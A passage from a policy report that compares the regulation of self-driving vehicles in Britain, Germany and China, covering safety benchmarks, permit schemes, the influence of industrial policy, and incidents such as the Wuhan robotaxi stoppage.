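The argument about measurement is the weakest. Industry respondents correctly told officials that no one had defined a standard above careful and competent. But according to the same consultation paper, no clear definition of careful and competent emerged either, and the government adopted that standard anyway by turning it into a list of behaviours. It could have done the same with a stricter one. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering an approach for automated lane keeping that defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the national training programme for driving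 examiners. Participants in the government's public workshops suggested using Britain's advanced driving exam. Either would give officials something definite to test against, and would probably be stricter than many people imagine when they hear "careful". The phrase "careful and competent" is loose enough for officials to make the standard much tougher or much easier without rewording the statement.

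The government has a stronger case for rejecting a numerical target for now. Suppose that careful drivers have one serious crash in every 10 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to cover about 30 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. Twelve cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need 50 years to cover that distance, so small pilots cannot supply this evidence. The government could still set a target for a later date, when the fleet is larger and the annual reports contain useful data.

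The government pointed out that a draft United Nations regulation uses the same "careful and competent" benchmark. A higher British standard could mean extra requirements for companies that had already met the UN ones. Matching the UN text lowers costs for foreign companies coming to Britain as well as for British companies selling abroad, so it is at least as consistent with a wish to help the industry as a whole as with a wish to help Wayve.

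The argument about delay links safety most closely to industrial aims, and whether it is right depends on numbers the government has not published. Suppose the lower standard prevents 20 serious injuries a year starting now, and a higher one would prevent 30 a year but start two years later. After six years each would have prevented 120 injuries, and the higher standard would then pull ahead. But if fleets grow and each year's growth builds on the last, a late start means a smaller fleet in every later year, and the lower standard can stay ahead for much longer. A strict rule might also persuade companies to go elsewhere, in which case it would prevent no injuries. In the same paper, the government asked the public which costs and benefits to count when appraising the options, so it chose its preferred level before finishing its appraisal.

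However, the research company DG Cities found that raising the standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support for self-driving vehicles. The government's own workshops found moderate support for the proposed benchmark, and support grew when people understood that it was higher than the average driver's standard. A stricter rule might therefore attract nervous passengers. The government mentioned this finding but did not weigh it against the drawbacks of delay.

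Officials wrote, and may have believed, that the lower standard would save lives by allowing automated vehicles to be deployed sooner. The record does not show them giving up a requirement that they believed would do more good than harm. But early deployment was also the government's industrial goal. The safety and industrial motives are hard to separate because both support the same decision.

### Support for the industry, by date

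The call for evidence on the safety principles opened on 10 June 2025, the same day ministers announced that they would bring forward pilots of driverless passenger services.

| Date | What the government did |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | Moved driverless pilots forward to spring 2026, with a forecast of 38,000 jobs and £42 billion for the economy by 2035; opened the call for evidence on safety principles |
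| February 2026 | Invested £25 million in Wayve through the British Business Bank |
| April 2026 | Launched the Sovereign AI fund at Wayve |
| 12 May 2026 | Signed its memorandum with Wayve |
| 15 May 2026 | Opened the permit scheme for driverless passenger services |
| 17 June 2026 | Published the draft statement of safety principles |

Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, complained that the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, never explained where the forecast 38,000 jobs would come from, and said that thousands of drivers would surely lose theirs. Wolmar is a transport writer who has doubted driverless cars for years, but the objection is fair, because new jobs at a software company don't show the net effect on employment if the software replaces taxi drivers.

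The state's investment in Wayve in February 2026 cannot have caused the benchmark, which ministers proposed in August 2022 and Parliament wrote into law in May 2024. Governments of both main parties have kept the same phrase. The choice between "equivalent to" and "higher than" stayed open until June 2026, after the investment, but continuity with the 2022 proposal is still the simpler explanation for the outcome.

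The timetable matters more than the benchmark itself, and it shows the industrial aim more clearly. The permit scheme opened a month before the government published a draft of its safety principles, and about a year before the main authorisation system is due. A company could therefore carry passengers without a driver before Parliament had approved the standard that it required in 2024. Officials can judge such pilots using the driving examiners' assessment framework, which the driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have together adapted for self-driving cars. Parliament has not debated this framework, though it may be a good test. Running pilots first is a normal way to learn, but ministers chose this order to start services sooner.

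### Does the regime favour Wayve?

The published rules do not reserve the British market for British companies. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, wants to run a service in London, as does Freenow, a taxi app owned by the American company Lyft that is working with China's Baidu. The permit scheme is open to all of them. The ten principles do not require a particular sensor, map or type of software, where a government could most easily have tailored a rule to one company's product. The government also cited Waymo's crash figures from the United States as evidence that self-driving cars can drive more safely than humans.

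Some of the choices could still help Wayve more than its rivals. A numerical safety target would have favoured Waymo, which can offer tens of millions of driverless American miles as evidence, over Wayve, whose London passengers still ride with a driver. Such a target could have been a case of what Salop and Scheffman call raising rivals' costs. The government spared Wayve that disadvantage by setting a lower standard and judging behaviour. It also spared every other newcomer, and the shortage of British data would explain the decision even if the government had not considered Wayve.

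The tenth principle may have a similar effect. When a company compares its vehicles with human drivers, it has to use data from comparable places and from drivers who sufficiently represent careful drivers in Great Britain. A company that developed its system on London's streets should find this easier than one that developed its system in Phoenix. This requirement too has a good safety reason, since results from wide American roads may not carry over to London's. London politicians with no stake in Wayve have made the same point.

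The memorandum deserves more suspicion than either of these choices because it raises possible work on safety assurance, the methods for showing that a system is safe enough. If Wayve helps develop those methods, officials will learn most about the kind of evidence Wayve finds easy to produce, as Puller's model would suggest. Officials could reduce this risk by publishing the methods and inviting Waymo and Baidu to work on them too. The agreement alone doesn't prove that any of this has happened, and there is no authorisation decision yet to show whether the minister treats the companies alike.

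If the government has been trying to rush its champion through, it has not succeeded. Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, but *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explained that they did so under the licensing system for private hire vehicles, or minicabs, rather than the new permit scheme. *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London* (Ingham, 2026) had reported in August that Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, had granted the licences. Under that system, a licensed driver must sit in the driving seat, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the car throughout the trip. Wayve called it the country's first autonomous ride-hailing service, but the cars do not travel autonomously under the Act's definition, because someone is watching the road and ready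 to step in.

The service is also tiny, with 12 vehicles on an app that has 45,000 other licensed drivers in the city, according to Kersley (2026) in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*. Anonymous sources had told the *Financial Times* that TfL caused the delay by refusing to produce guidance that companies needed. After two weeks of talking to TfL insiders, companies and researchers, Kersley thought the causes were more complicated. They included infighting at TfL, a power struggle at City Hall and the limits of the technology, which even a very supportive government can do little about.

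### London's consent

Companies apply for passenger permits through the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs the scheme for the transport secretary. If a service resembles a taxi or minicab, the local licensing authority must also consent. In London that authority is Transport for London, so a body outside the national government can stop any company, including Wayve, from running such a service there.

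It can do so only once. The national government issues the permit, monitors the service and takes any enforcement action. TfL's strategy director, Christine Calderato, told the London Assembly that the authority could not attach conditions to a permit and would have no continuing role after launch. Wright (2026), in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*, doubted that TfL could enforce any promises it obtained from a company in return for consent. An authority in this position has good reason to be slow, because it cannot correct the mistake if it agrees too early. If it could withdraw a permit, it might be willing to let a few cars operate. The government wanted services to start, but it may have made that harder by keeping the later powers for itself.

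The London Assembly Transport Committee, whose elected members scrutinise the mayor, published its own inquiry in October, *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). It objected that the operators' safety claims came from American cities and might not apply to London's complicated roads. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived there, had also questioned these claims. Witnesses described cars that hesitated or made unexpected manoeuvres, and awkward encounters with emergency services. The vehicles on trial cannot take wheelchairs, and there would be no driver to help older or disabled passengers. The committee also heard no convincing plan for helping a passenger who falls ill or is assaulted. It worried about congestion, delays to buses and the livelihoods of minicab drivers, and concluded that it had not heard enough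 evidence that London should welcome the services.

Only some of these objections concern driving safety. A safe robotaxi could still block a bus lane or put a driver out of work, and a committee that answers to London's voters can be expected to care about both. The committee's doubts about American evidence are harder to dismiss, since the consultation paper cautions that Waymo's results may differ from those of other companies and future UK services. A YouGov poll for the committee in June found 42% of Londoners opposed to the vehicles and 29% in favour. This opposition is a problem for the industry as well as City Hall, because people who distrust robotaxis are unlikely to order them.

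The committee wants TfL to have the power to issue and withdraw permits and limit the number of vehicles once the full Act applies in 2027. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, has been lobbying for more powers and has raised the possibility of a cap. The national government may also have become less enthusiastic. Wright reported that the team around Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, seemed uneasy about the pace, so the change of leader may slow the programme more than any safety rule has.

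In mid-October, five months after the permit scheme opened, Wright found that Waymo and two partnerships, Wayve with Uber and Freenow with Baidu, had not formally applied. At the start of November, the Wayve and Uber trips still had drivers on board, and TfL had cleared modifications for trials of up to 15 cars. Freenow and Baidu, which have been testing in the borough of Brent with safety operators since July, expect to offer public rides in 2027 but have not said whether these will be driverless. On 3 December, London Assembly members asked the mayor and TfL to study how public transport could use the technology instead (*Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026). No company had announced a permit by then.

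## Germany's Level 4 law

Germany has had a complete set of rules for driverless vehicles since July 2022, five years before Britain expects its own to apply in full. But *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), reports that on 27 April 2026 the federal motor authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), said no vehicle in the country held a Level 4 operating permit. The government wrote the law partly to keep German carmakers ahead, and several of its provisions suit them. The rules are nonetheless demanding, but the delay in starting services seems to have more to do with the vehicles and the business than with the approval process.

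### Three approvals for regular service

In 2021 parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow Level 4 vehicles in fixed operating areas. The transport ministry set out the details in an ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022). Each vehicle needs three approvals before it can enter regular service.

| Approval | Who applies | Who decides | What the applicant must provide |
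|---|---|---|---|
| Operating permit | Maker | KBA | A declaration of compliance, safety and IT security plans, a manual, a catalogue of test scenarios |
| Operating area | Owner | State authority, or the federal motorway company on its roads | A map of the route network, the operating permit, evidence of qualified staff |
| Registration | Owner | Registration office | Both earlier approvals and insurance |

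Before granting an operating permit, the KBA checks the maker's documents and examines a vehicle that the maker lends it free of charge. It can hand the testing to an outside body. The vehicle must recognise people, animals and objects, predict how they will move, and brake or swerve accordingly. If it cannot avoid all harm, it must put human life first, and the software may not rank people by age, sex or other personal traits. The KBA must also approve any later change to the vehicle before the maker uses it.

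The ordinance contains two safety tests. The KBA may issue a permit only if the vehicle endangers neither life nor limb, a condition no car could meet if officials read it literally. The state authority must find that the vehicle does not endanger people significantly beyond the ordinary risk of local traffic. This second test is looser than Britain's "careful and competent driver" standard, because ordinary traffic includes drunk and tired drivers. The strictness of the German system therefore depends on how the KBA interprets its own condition, and by April it had issued no permit that would show this.

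The state authority must consult the municipality. The authority can add conditions at any time, including a temporary ban on carrying passengers, and must withdraw its approval if the area is no longer safe for the vehicle. German states have the continuing control that London's politicians want Transport for London to have, but only after a vehicle has received its operating permit.

Companies used to need an exemption from every state they tested in, but now they need only one permit from the KBA. The permit is usually valid for up to four years and doesn't require an approved operating area. In return, a trained person must be on site, watch the vehicle constantly and be able to override it. The KBA had approved about 250 test vehicles by April 2026.

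### Technical supervision and remote driving

The law replaces the driver with a person called the "technical supervision". This person does not have to watch the vehicle constantly and may supervise several at once, but must always be ready to switch off the driving system or approve a manoeuvre. Suppose a van meets a broken-down lorry on a road with a solid centre line. The van stops, proposes driving round the lorry and sends the supervisor data about the scene. If the supervisor agrees, the van carries out the manoeuvre itself. The van must not follow an instruction that would endanger someone.

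Germany's federal government explained this design in the memorandum to its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). Under the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, somebody has to be able to deactivate a driverless vehicle. The government insisted on a named individual because it feared that a company's internal organisation could interfere with the job. The treaty explains this part of the law better than industrial strategy does.

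The supervisor must have an engineering degree or a technician's qualification, a driving licence and training from the vehicle's maker. Assistants need only three years' experience with transport or vehicles, plus yearly training. After an emergency stop, the supervisor must contact the passengers and find out what went wrong before the vehicle continues. The bill had defined a safe stop only by the safety of other road users and third parties. A committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, rewrote the definition, and the final law also covers the people in the vehicle.

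A supervisor approves manoeuvres but does not steer. Since December 2025, a separate ordinance has allowed people to drive vehicles remotely. Each vehicle needs its own permit, although one application can cover many identical vehicles (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025). In its draft of the ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr said it wanted to support the car industry's transformation, keep jobs and value creation in Germany, and meet climate targets (*Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung*, 2024). Remote driving could also help Level 4 operators by letting them rescue a stranded vehicle without sending someone out to it.

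### Who is liable and who does the work

If a driverless vehicle injures someone, its owner is liable even if the owner did nothing wrong, as with ordinary cars in Germany. A software failure does not usually excuse the owner, and the victim can claim directly from the owner's insurer. For automated driving, the law doubles the maximum liability for personal injury to €10 million. The bill also removed an exemption for vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h, which would otherwise have covered slow shuttle buses. The technical supervisor is liable only for negligence, and the owner must insure the supervisor as well.

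The carmaker is liable for defects, including faulty software. In practice, the insurer pays first and then tries to recover the money from the carmaker. The Bundestag's research service found that this often fails because the insurer cannot get the data to prove a specific fault. For now, carmakers are therefore better protected than the formal rules suggest. A new European directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product and makes it easier for injured people to prove a defect in a complex system.

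The owner is also responsible for most of the daily work. Before service each day, somebody has to test-drive the vehicle and then check its brakes, steering, lights, tyres and sensors. A full inspection is required every 90 days, and the official roadworthiness test every six months. The German government expected compliance to cost commercial owners about €10.5 million a year and manufacturers about €300,000, or 3% of the total. Manufacturers would pay roughly another €500,000 a year in permit fees. Officials could not estimate the cost of some duties.

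This division resembles the case that Laufer and colleagues modelled, in which the law burdens the businesses that use a product and spares its developer. It may not be meant to favour carmakers, since German law made car owners liable long before self-driving cars existed. The estimate also leaves out the cost of making the vehicle safe, which is far larger than the cost of the paperwork. A carmaker that runs its own fleet, as Volkswagen does through its ride-service subsidiary MOIA, also has the owner's duties.

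### The industrial aims

The government was open about its interest in the industry. In 2015 it adopted a strategy for automated driving whose title listed three aims, which were to remain the leading supplier, become the leading market and begin regular operation. The 2021 bill took up the same aims. In its "Alternatives" section, the government wrote that there were none, because further waiting would endanger Germany's leading position. It also expected fewer crashes, lower emissions and better transport for older people and rural areas. A new federal strategy in December 2024 again aimed to move autonomous vehicles from testing into regular service.

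Industry shared the ambition. The digital association Bitkom (2021) called the planned law the first of its kind in the world and an international blueprint that would strengthen Germany as a business location. The car industry's association, VDA (2021), whose members and their suppliers employed about 833,000 people, also commented on the drafts but complained that ministers, apparently in a hurry, had set a very short deadline.

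The bill's rules on evidence are the clearest sign that the hurry affected safety requirements. International technical standards did not yet exist, so the KBA could not check everything. The Bundesregierung proposed accepting the maker's own declaration on such points for a transitional period, to avoid slowing the technology's momentum. The proposal put some self-certification inside a pre-approval system for an openly industrial reason. The 2022 ordinance closed at least part of the gap by giving the KBA its own technical requirements to check.

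Another provision suits the way carmakers do business by letting them sell an ordinary car with a "sleeping" automated function, such as driverless parking, and switch it on later by software update once the KBA agrees. Bitkom welcomed the plan for special rules on automated parking. But foreign makers can use the provision too, and elsewhere the government deliberately kept its wording technology-neutral. For example, it left "system limits" undefined because different makers' vehicles would have different abilities.

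The Level 4 law built on a 2017 law that let drivers of Level 3 cars turn away from the road but required them to take over when prompted. The 2017 law was meant for private cars, which German makers sell all over the world, while the Level 4 law was meant mostly for shuttles, deliveries and ride services within a limited area. Both times, Germany acted before the United Nations or the European Union had rules for using such vehicles. Carmakers gained legal certainty at home, but a German Level 4 permit does not allow them to sell the same vehicle in France.

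### Why driverless service did not follow

In July 2026 MOIA was carrying passengers in Hamburg in self-driving ID. Buzz vans, with safety operators on board. Volkswagen plans to start series production of the van in Hanover in 2027. Mercedes-Benz has also been working on robotaxis, and both companies had aimed to put Level 4 vehicles into service for business customers in Germany in 2026. Around 15 public transport projects were testing buses and shuttles by the spring, but none had moved into regular operation.

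Companies mostly blame the rules. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) argues that the daily test drive is unnecessary because modern systems diagnose their own faults. The public transport association VDV objects that even a software update for passengers' comfort could trigger a new assessment of the whole system. Researchers at the Fraunhofer institute IAO found that companies feared that procedures would differ between states and considered the required staff qualifications too high. MOIA complains that the United States and China have leaner rules.

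Fischer (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, described a test vehicle with no driver's position, the "driveboard" of a project called U-Shift. A test permit requires someone on site who can override the system, so Fischer proposed adding a driver's position for the trials. A rule that protects the public during tests can therefore be hardest for the newest designs to meet.

The approval burden is nevertheless a weak explanation for the years without service. VDV itself said in 2025 that the law already made regular driverless operation possible in principle. Many of the owner's duties start only once a vehicle is in service, so they could discourage a maker from applying but could not make the KBA refuse. The absence of permits does not show how many companies applied. The research service also points out that studies of the obstacles often draw on industry opinion, so when a study and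 an association agree, both may be relying on the same complaint.

The state of the technology fits the timing better. In July 2022 the European Commission told a member of the European Parliament that running vehicles safely without a driver was still technically very difficult, and that industry expected only small numbers of vehicles for the next two or three years. Four years later MOIA still had staff on board its vehicles. By then Waymo had driven well over 100 million driverless miles in the United States, so the technology existed, but no German company had shown that it could do the same. The German rules may have deterred Waymo. If so, they delayed service by keeping out the company most ready to provide it.

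In early 2026, Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced that they were dropping Level 3 from their new models. Both companies already had KBA approval for their systems, and the reasons were mainly commercial. The systems cost buyers about €6,000 extra and worked only in narrow conditions. Mercedes-Benz's could drive at up to 95 km/h in the right-hand motorway lane when following another vehicle. BMW cited a mismatch between cost and demand, and press reports gave a similar reason for Mercedes-Benz. The limits on where the systems worked also reduced demand, so the regulatory and commercial causes cannot be completely separated.

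The greatest saving from Level 4 comes from removing the driver. Suppose an operator runs 20 vans for one shift, with one supervisor for every five vans and a half-hour daily check on each van. The four supervisors and ten hours of checks add up to a little over five full-time shifts, compared with 20 for drivers. Scrapping the checks would save only about one more shift. If every van needs a safety operator, the company still pays 20 people, and the vans cost far more than ordinary ones. On these figures, the inspections that Bitkom dislikes affect costs much less than whether the vans can drive without a safety operator.

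A company also has to spread its development costs over many vehicles. European approval for driverless vehicles has so far covered only small series of up to 1,500 a year, and the companies and associations that the research service surveyed want this limit lifted. The limit had little effect while nobody had a finished product, but it would matter much more to Volkswagen once the Hanover factory is running.

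### The KBA and German carmakers

The KBA has been too trusting of carmakers before. In September 2015 American authorities accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. The KBA had approved many of these cars. A European Parliament inquiry in 2017 found that national authorities had not looked for such software, although it was illegal, and blamed them and the Commission for maladministration. In a German parliamentary inquiry, the governing parties' majority cleared the federal government, but the opposition dissented.

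The KBA said in its defence that it had followed the laboratory procedure that European law then required, and that Volkswagen had concealed the software. Once the fraud was public, the KBA ordered Volkswagen to recall 2.4 million cars in Germany. But in 2023 an administrative court in Schleswig ruled that the KBA had been wrong to accept the updated software in some of these cars, because it still reduced exhaust cleaning at certain outside temperatures. The KBA had considered this necessary to protect the engine. The episode shows how easily an authority can miss a fault when it relies on a manufacturer's account of its own software, though it doesn't prove that the KBA deliberately favoured Volkswagen.

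Self-driving vehicles increase that danger, since almost everything that matters for safety is in the software. The 2022 ordinance offers some protection by letting the KBA demand access to a maker's software and algorithms, and by requiring it to revoke a permit if the maker falsified test results or withheld important data. These powers will help only if the KBA has enough specialists to use them. In 2021 the government expected the new tasks to cost the authority about €900,000 a year in staff, which would not pay for many software engineers.

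There is less evidence that Germany uses its rules to keep foreign companies out. In July 2026 the Chinese self-driving company Momenta received a permit to test Level 4 vehicles throughout the country. Test permits do not normally require a fixed area, so nationwide validity was not a special favour. Still, a government determined to protect Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz could have found a reason to delay the permit.

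Momenta's test permit is only modest evidence that Germany is open to foreign companies. Its test vehicles need a person on board, so they take no business from a German driverless service. Mercedes-Benz and Bosch, the largest German car supplier, have both invested in Momenta, so its success would also benefit German industry. A harder test of Germany's openness will come when a foreign company with no German partner applies for an operating permit. The KBA accepts a permit from another EU country only if it finds that the foreign authority applied an equivalent standard. This check can protect the public from a careless authority abroad, but it can also delay a competitor.

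Volkswagen has asked for rules closer to open protectionism. In a December 2024 paper, it called for requiring companies to write at least part of the code for self-driving systems in Europe, and to store and process the vehicles' data only in the EU. It gave data protection and security as reasons for the storage rule. Where code is written is a poor guide to how safely a car drives, and the coding rule would burden American and Chinese companies the most. German law does not make the origin of code a condition for an operating permit. Volkswagen might also struggle to meet the coding rule, because it buys the driving system for the ID. Buzz from Mobileye, an Israeli company.

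## China's rules for self-driving vehicles

China put driverless vehicles into service without first passing a full national law for them, whereas Germany passed such a law and had no driverless service four years later. By early 2026 Baidu, a Chinese internet company, had hundreds of robotaxis in more than a dozen cities, while the national traffic law still had no chapter on automated vehicles. Cities wrote their own rules, aiming to attract the industry as well as keep streets safe. National ministries tightened their requirements in 2025 and 2026, after a fatal crash and a mass breakdown. The new requirements are demanding, but they also clear the way for the stronger Chinese companies to sell automated cars in large numbers.

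### Cities open the roads and ministries admit the cars

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) decides which vehicle models companies may make and sell, and leads work on the mandatory technical standards for automated driving. Cities decide which companies may test on their streets, when the safety driver can leave the car and when the company can charge fares. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a reference guide on NewlyPossible.org, lists about two dozen cities, provinces and regions with their own rules. The guide was built with language models and says it is not authoritative, so the finer details below that come from it are less certain than the main dates.

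Shenzhen, the technology centre next to Hong Kong, passed the first of these local laws in June 2022. As a special economic zone, it can adapt some national laws. Its law covers road tests, registration and liability. Under registration rules from March 2026, a Level 3 or Level 4 vehicle can get plates if it appears in the national catalogue of approved models or in Shenzhen's own, provided it stays in the city. Shanghai requires vehicles in commercial service to be in the national catalogue. A company with a working car but no national approval therefore has a reason to start in Shenzhen.

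The steps are clearest in Pingshan, a Shenzhen district that issued rules for paid driverless pilots in April 2026. A company generally has to drive 15,000 km in the district before it can test without anyone in the driver's seat. Five matching cars can pool their distance, so they would finish this stage in 15 days if each covered 200 km a day. The company then has to drive another 8,000 km with the driver's seat empty before it can run a driverless demonstration service. Each car has to complete 240 hours or 1,000 km of that service before the company can charge for rides. The first two stages add up to about 14,000 miles, roughly a two-thousandth of the 30 million miles needed in the British example to show that a fleet is as safe as careful drivers. Driving these distances can reveal faults such as braking for shadows, but not how often a car will seriously injure someone.

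Pingshan also rewards companies for coming early. For ordinary paid pilots, it requires 30,000 km of earlier service anywhere in China, or 10,000 km in Pingshan. A safety official could reasonably ask for local experience, as in Britain's draft principles. But the district's economic planning office, the Development and Reform Bureau, leads the group that reviews the applications. The city's planning commission included faster commercial operation of self-driving vehicles in a March 2026 plan to improve the business environment, according to GMT8 Press' *Shenzhen* (2026).

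Cities that compete for the industry may still set strict requirements. Before a company can run a paid pilot, Jiangmen, a smaller city in Guangdong, requires 200,000 km of testing, 100,000 km of demonstration service and, for passenger services, 10,000 passengers, thresholds that only an established company can meet. Beijing's law took effect in April 2025, and its detailed rules require companies to operate with a safety officer before they go driverless. Wuhan's law, in force since March 2025, includes promotion of the industry in its title, and Baidu built up a fleet of hundreds of vehicles there. Beijing and Shenzhen both provide for recognising results from other places, so a company may be able to accumulate kilometres in a lenient city and count them in a stricter one.

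Some cities also have their own champions. Shanghai issued its first eight permits for commercial demonstration services in July 2025, and four went to companies linked to SAIC, the carmaker that the city government owns, according to *Baidu, PonyAI among eight firms granted Shanghai Robotaxi licenses* (2025). *Shanghai 'model' sets pace for robotaxi services* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) lists local taxi companies among the recipients, but also Baidu and Pony.ai, which come from elsewhere. *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou* (Monika, 2026) reports that the carmaker won approval in October 2026 for robotaxi demonstrations throughout Guangzhou, its home city. Local favouritism would explain these permits, but so would companies' tendency to test where their engineers live.

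### National goals for 2030

On 10 September 2026, nine central agencies published a plan for the connected and electric vehicle industry up to 2030. By then, they want large-scale use of vehicles with automated driving, highly automated driving on motorways, urban expressways and some city streets, and automated vehicles that are substantially safer than human drivers.

The plan treats safety rules as part of the industrial programme. It calls for better admission requirements and more safety standards alongside wider use, with MIIT in a leading role throughout. The ministry used similar language about its new safety standard in August, promising a sound regulatory mechanism to ensure the sector's "high-quality development", according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). A British minister might say the same, but in China one ministry is responsible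 for both the industry's growth and admitting its products to the market, so it has to settle any conflict between the two jobs internally.

### The Xiaomi crash and the first Level 3 permits

In March 2025 a Xiaomi electric car crashed on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three people. The driver had been using the car's Level 2 assistance system, which needs constant supervision. The government then warned leading carmakers that it would enforce safety rules more tightly, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). At a meeting that April, MIIT told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems could do and not to test or change them through remote software updates without approval.

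Both demands address ways that drivers misjudge a car. A buyer who has heard a Level 2 system advertised as self-driving is more likely to look away from the road, and an overnight update can make a car behave differently from how its owner expects. The demands also restrict carmakers in the areas where they were competing hardest, since assistance features help sell cars and updates let a company ship a feature first and improve it later.

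In July 2026 the government announced a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, in force from January 2027. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) lists requirements for their functions, data recording and user training. The standard covers the kind of system in the Xiaomi crash, which the better-known standard for Levels 3 and 4 does not. It also affects far more people, because about 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in early 2026 had Level 2 systems, according to Hunan Today's *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems* (2026). In August four agencies began a year of checks on whether carmakers had tested their systems properly and marketed them accurately. In September the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on crash compensation, which also covers misleading claims about automation.

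Chinese officials were already writing these rules before the crash. MIIT and three other ministries launched a pilot scheme for admitting Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles in November 2023. China issued its mandatory standard for vehicle software updates in August 2024, seven months before the crash, and a voluntary standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems that September. The crash probably made officials enforce the rules harder and sooner.

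China continued to move towards higher automation after the crash. On 15 December 2025, nine months later, MIIT approved the first two Level 3 cars, Changan's Deepal SL03 and the Arcfox Alpha S, under tight conditions. The Changan could drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic on certain roads in Chongqing, and the Arcfox at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. Both makers are state-owned, and each was approved for its home city. Two approvals are too few to show a pattern of favouritism towards state companies, though these look like favouritism. A cautious ministry might also begin with large companies whose managers it can summon.

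### The standard for Level 3 and Level 4

The mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, was ready on 30 July 2026, and MIIT announced it on 4 August. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers passenger and goods vehicles, but not automated parking.

China's mandatory standard requires an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver and to pose no unreasonable risks to anyone on the road, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). This benchmark is close to Britain's "careful and competent driver" and just as open to interpretation. It is also lower than the 2030 goal that automated vehicles should be much safer than human drivers.

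The more specific requirements cover the transfer of control between driver and car. People need a safe way to turn the system on and off, including an override that deactivates it. A Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver is ready to take over. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must carry out a "minimum-risk manoeuvre", a set sequence that brings it to the safest state it can reach. According to Asia Business Daily, the February draft required the car to be able to change lanes and stop where it would not block traffic. Makers must also tell buyers what level of automation the car has, where it works, what its limits are and when they must drive. They can do this through manuals, websites and the car's screen.

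Before a vehicle is approved, officials or their agents assess whether the company can manage safety from design to daily use and review its safety file, which resembles a safety case. They also have an outside organisation test the vehicle on a track, on public roads and in simulation. These tests should make officials less dependent on the company's own documents than critics fear British officials will be, though testers can try only a small share of the situations a car will meet.

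The 2024 standard covered many of the same topics, but it was voluntary. A company that fails the new standard may not make, sell or import the vehicle in China. The new rules also apply after approval. Yicai's *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* describes safety oversight for as long as the vehicle is in use.

Little in the standard is tailored to one company's technology. The journalist Henrik Bork noted that it does not require any particular sensor. Such a requirement would have been an easy way for MIIT to favor one Chinese carmaker over others.

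A separate draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which parliament published in August 2026, would hold the vehicle's manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic offences that occur while the system is driving, unless it can prove that the system was not to blame. The eastern city of Jiaxing instead holds the vehicle's owner or manager responsible. The national draft would give carmakers that can fix a faulty system a reason to do so. But many Chinese carmakers buy their driving systems from suppliers such as Huawei and Momenta, which would pay the penalty only if their contracts required it, much as the model developer escapes the legal duty in Laufer and colleagues' model.

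### The Wuhan stoppage

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan. Some passengers were stuck in fast-moving traffic, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). Local police said a system fault was the likely cause. In April, MIIT and two other agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis or pilot programs and told them to review their operations and monitor safety more closely.

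The government also stopped issuing new Level 4 permits, according to unnamed sources in *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* noted that Reuters could not immediately verify this. The ministries did not comment. If the sources are right, no company could add robotaxis, start a test project or enter a new city. Baidu also had to suspend its Wuhan service, while its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide said theirs were running normally.

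A freeze on new permits is quick and needs no finding of fault, but it is imprecise. The freeze stopped other companies from expanding whether or not they shared Baidu's problem, and it left their existing cars on the road although nobody outside the investigation knew whether those cars were affected.

Shenzhen, meanwhile, was moving the other way:

| 2026 | National government | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
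| April | Orders a safety review and reportedly stops new permits | Pingshan issues rules for paid driverless pilots |
| May | Review continues | Amends the 2022 law |
| Late June | Review ends | |
| July | Permits resume in some cities | The amendment takes effect, and Momenta gets a permit for trials |

The amendment passed on 25 May and took effect on 1 July, according to the city's official gazette, Shenzhen Municipal Government's *深圳市人民政府公报* (2026). Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) calls it the first major revision of the law. The city lowered its entry barriers and began to explore opening all its roads to robotaxis, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Shenzhen may not have meant to defy the ministries, since a city needs months to prepare such a law and this one took effect only after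 the review ended. But the city went ahead even though the breakdown had been serious enough to halt permits nationally.

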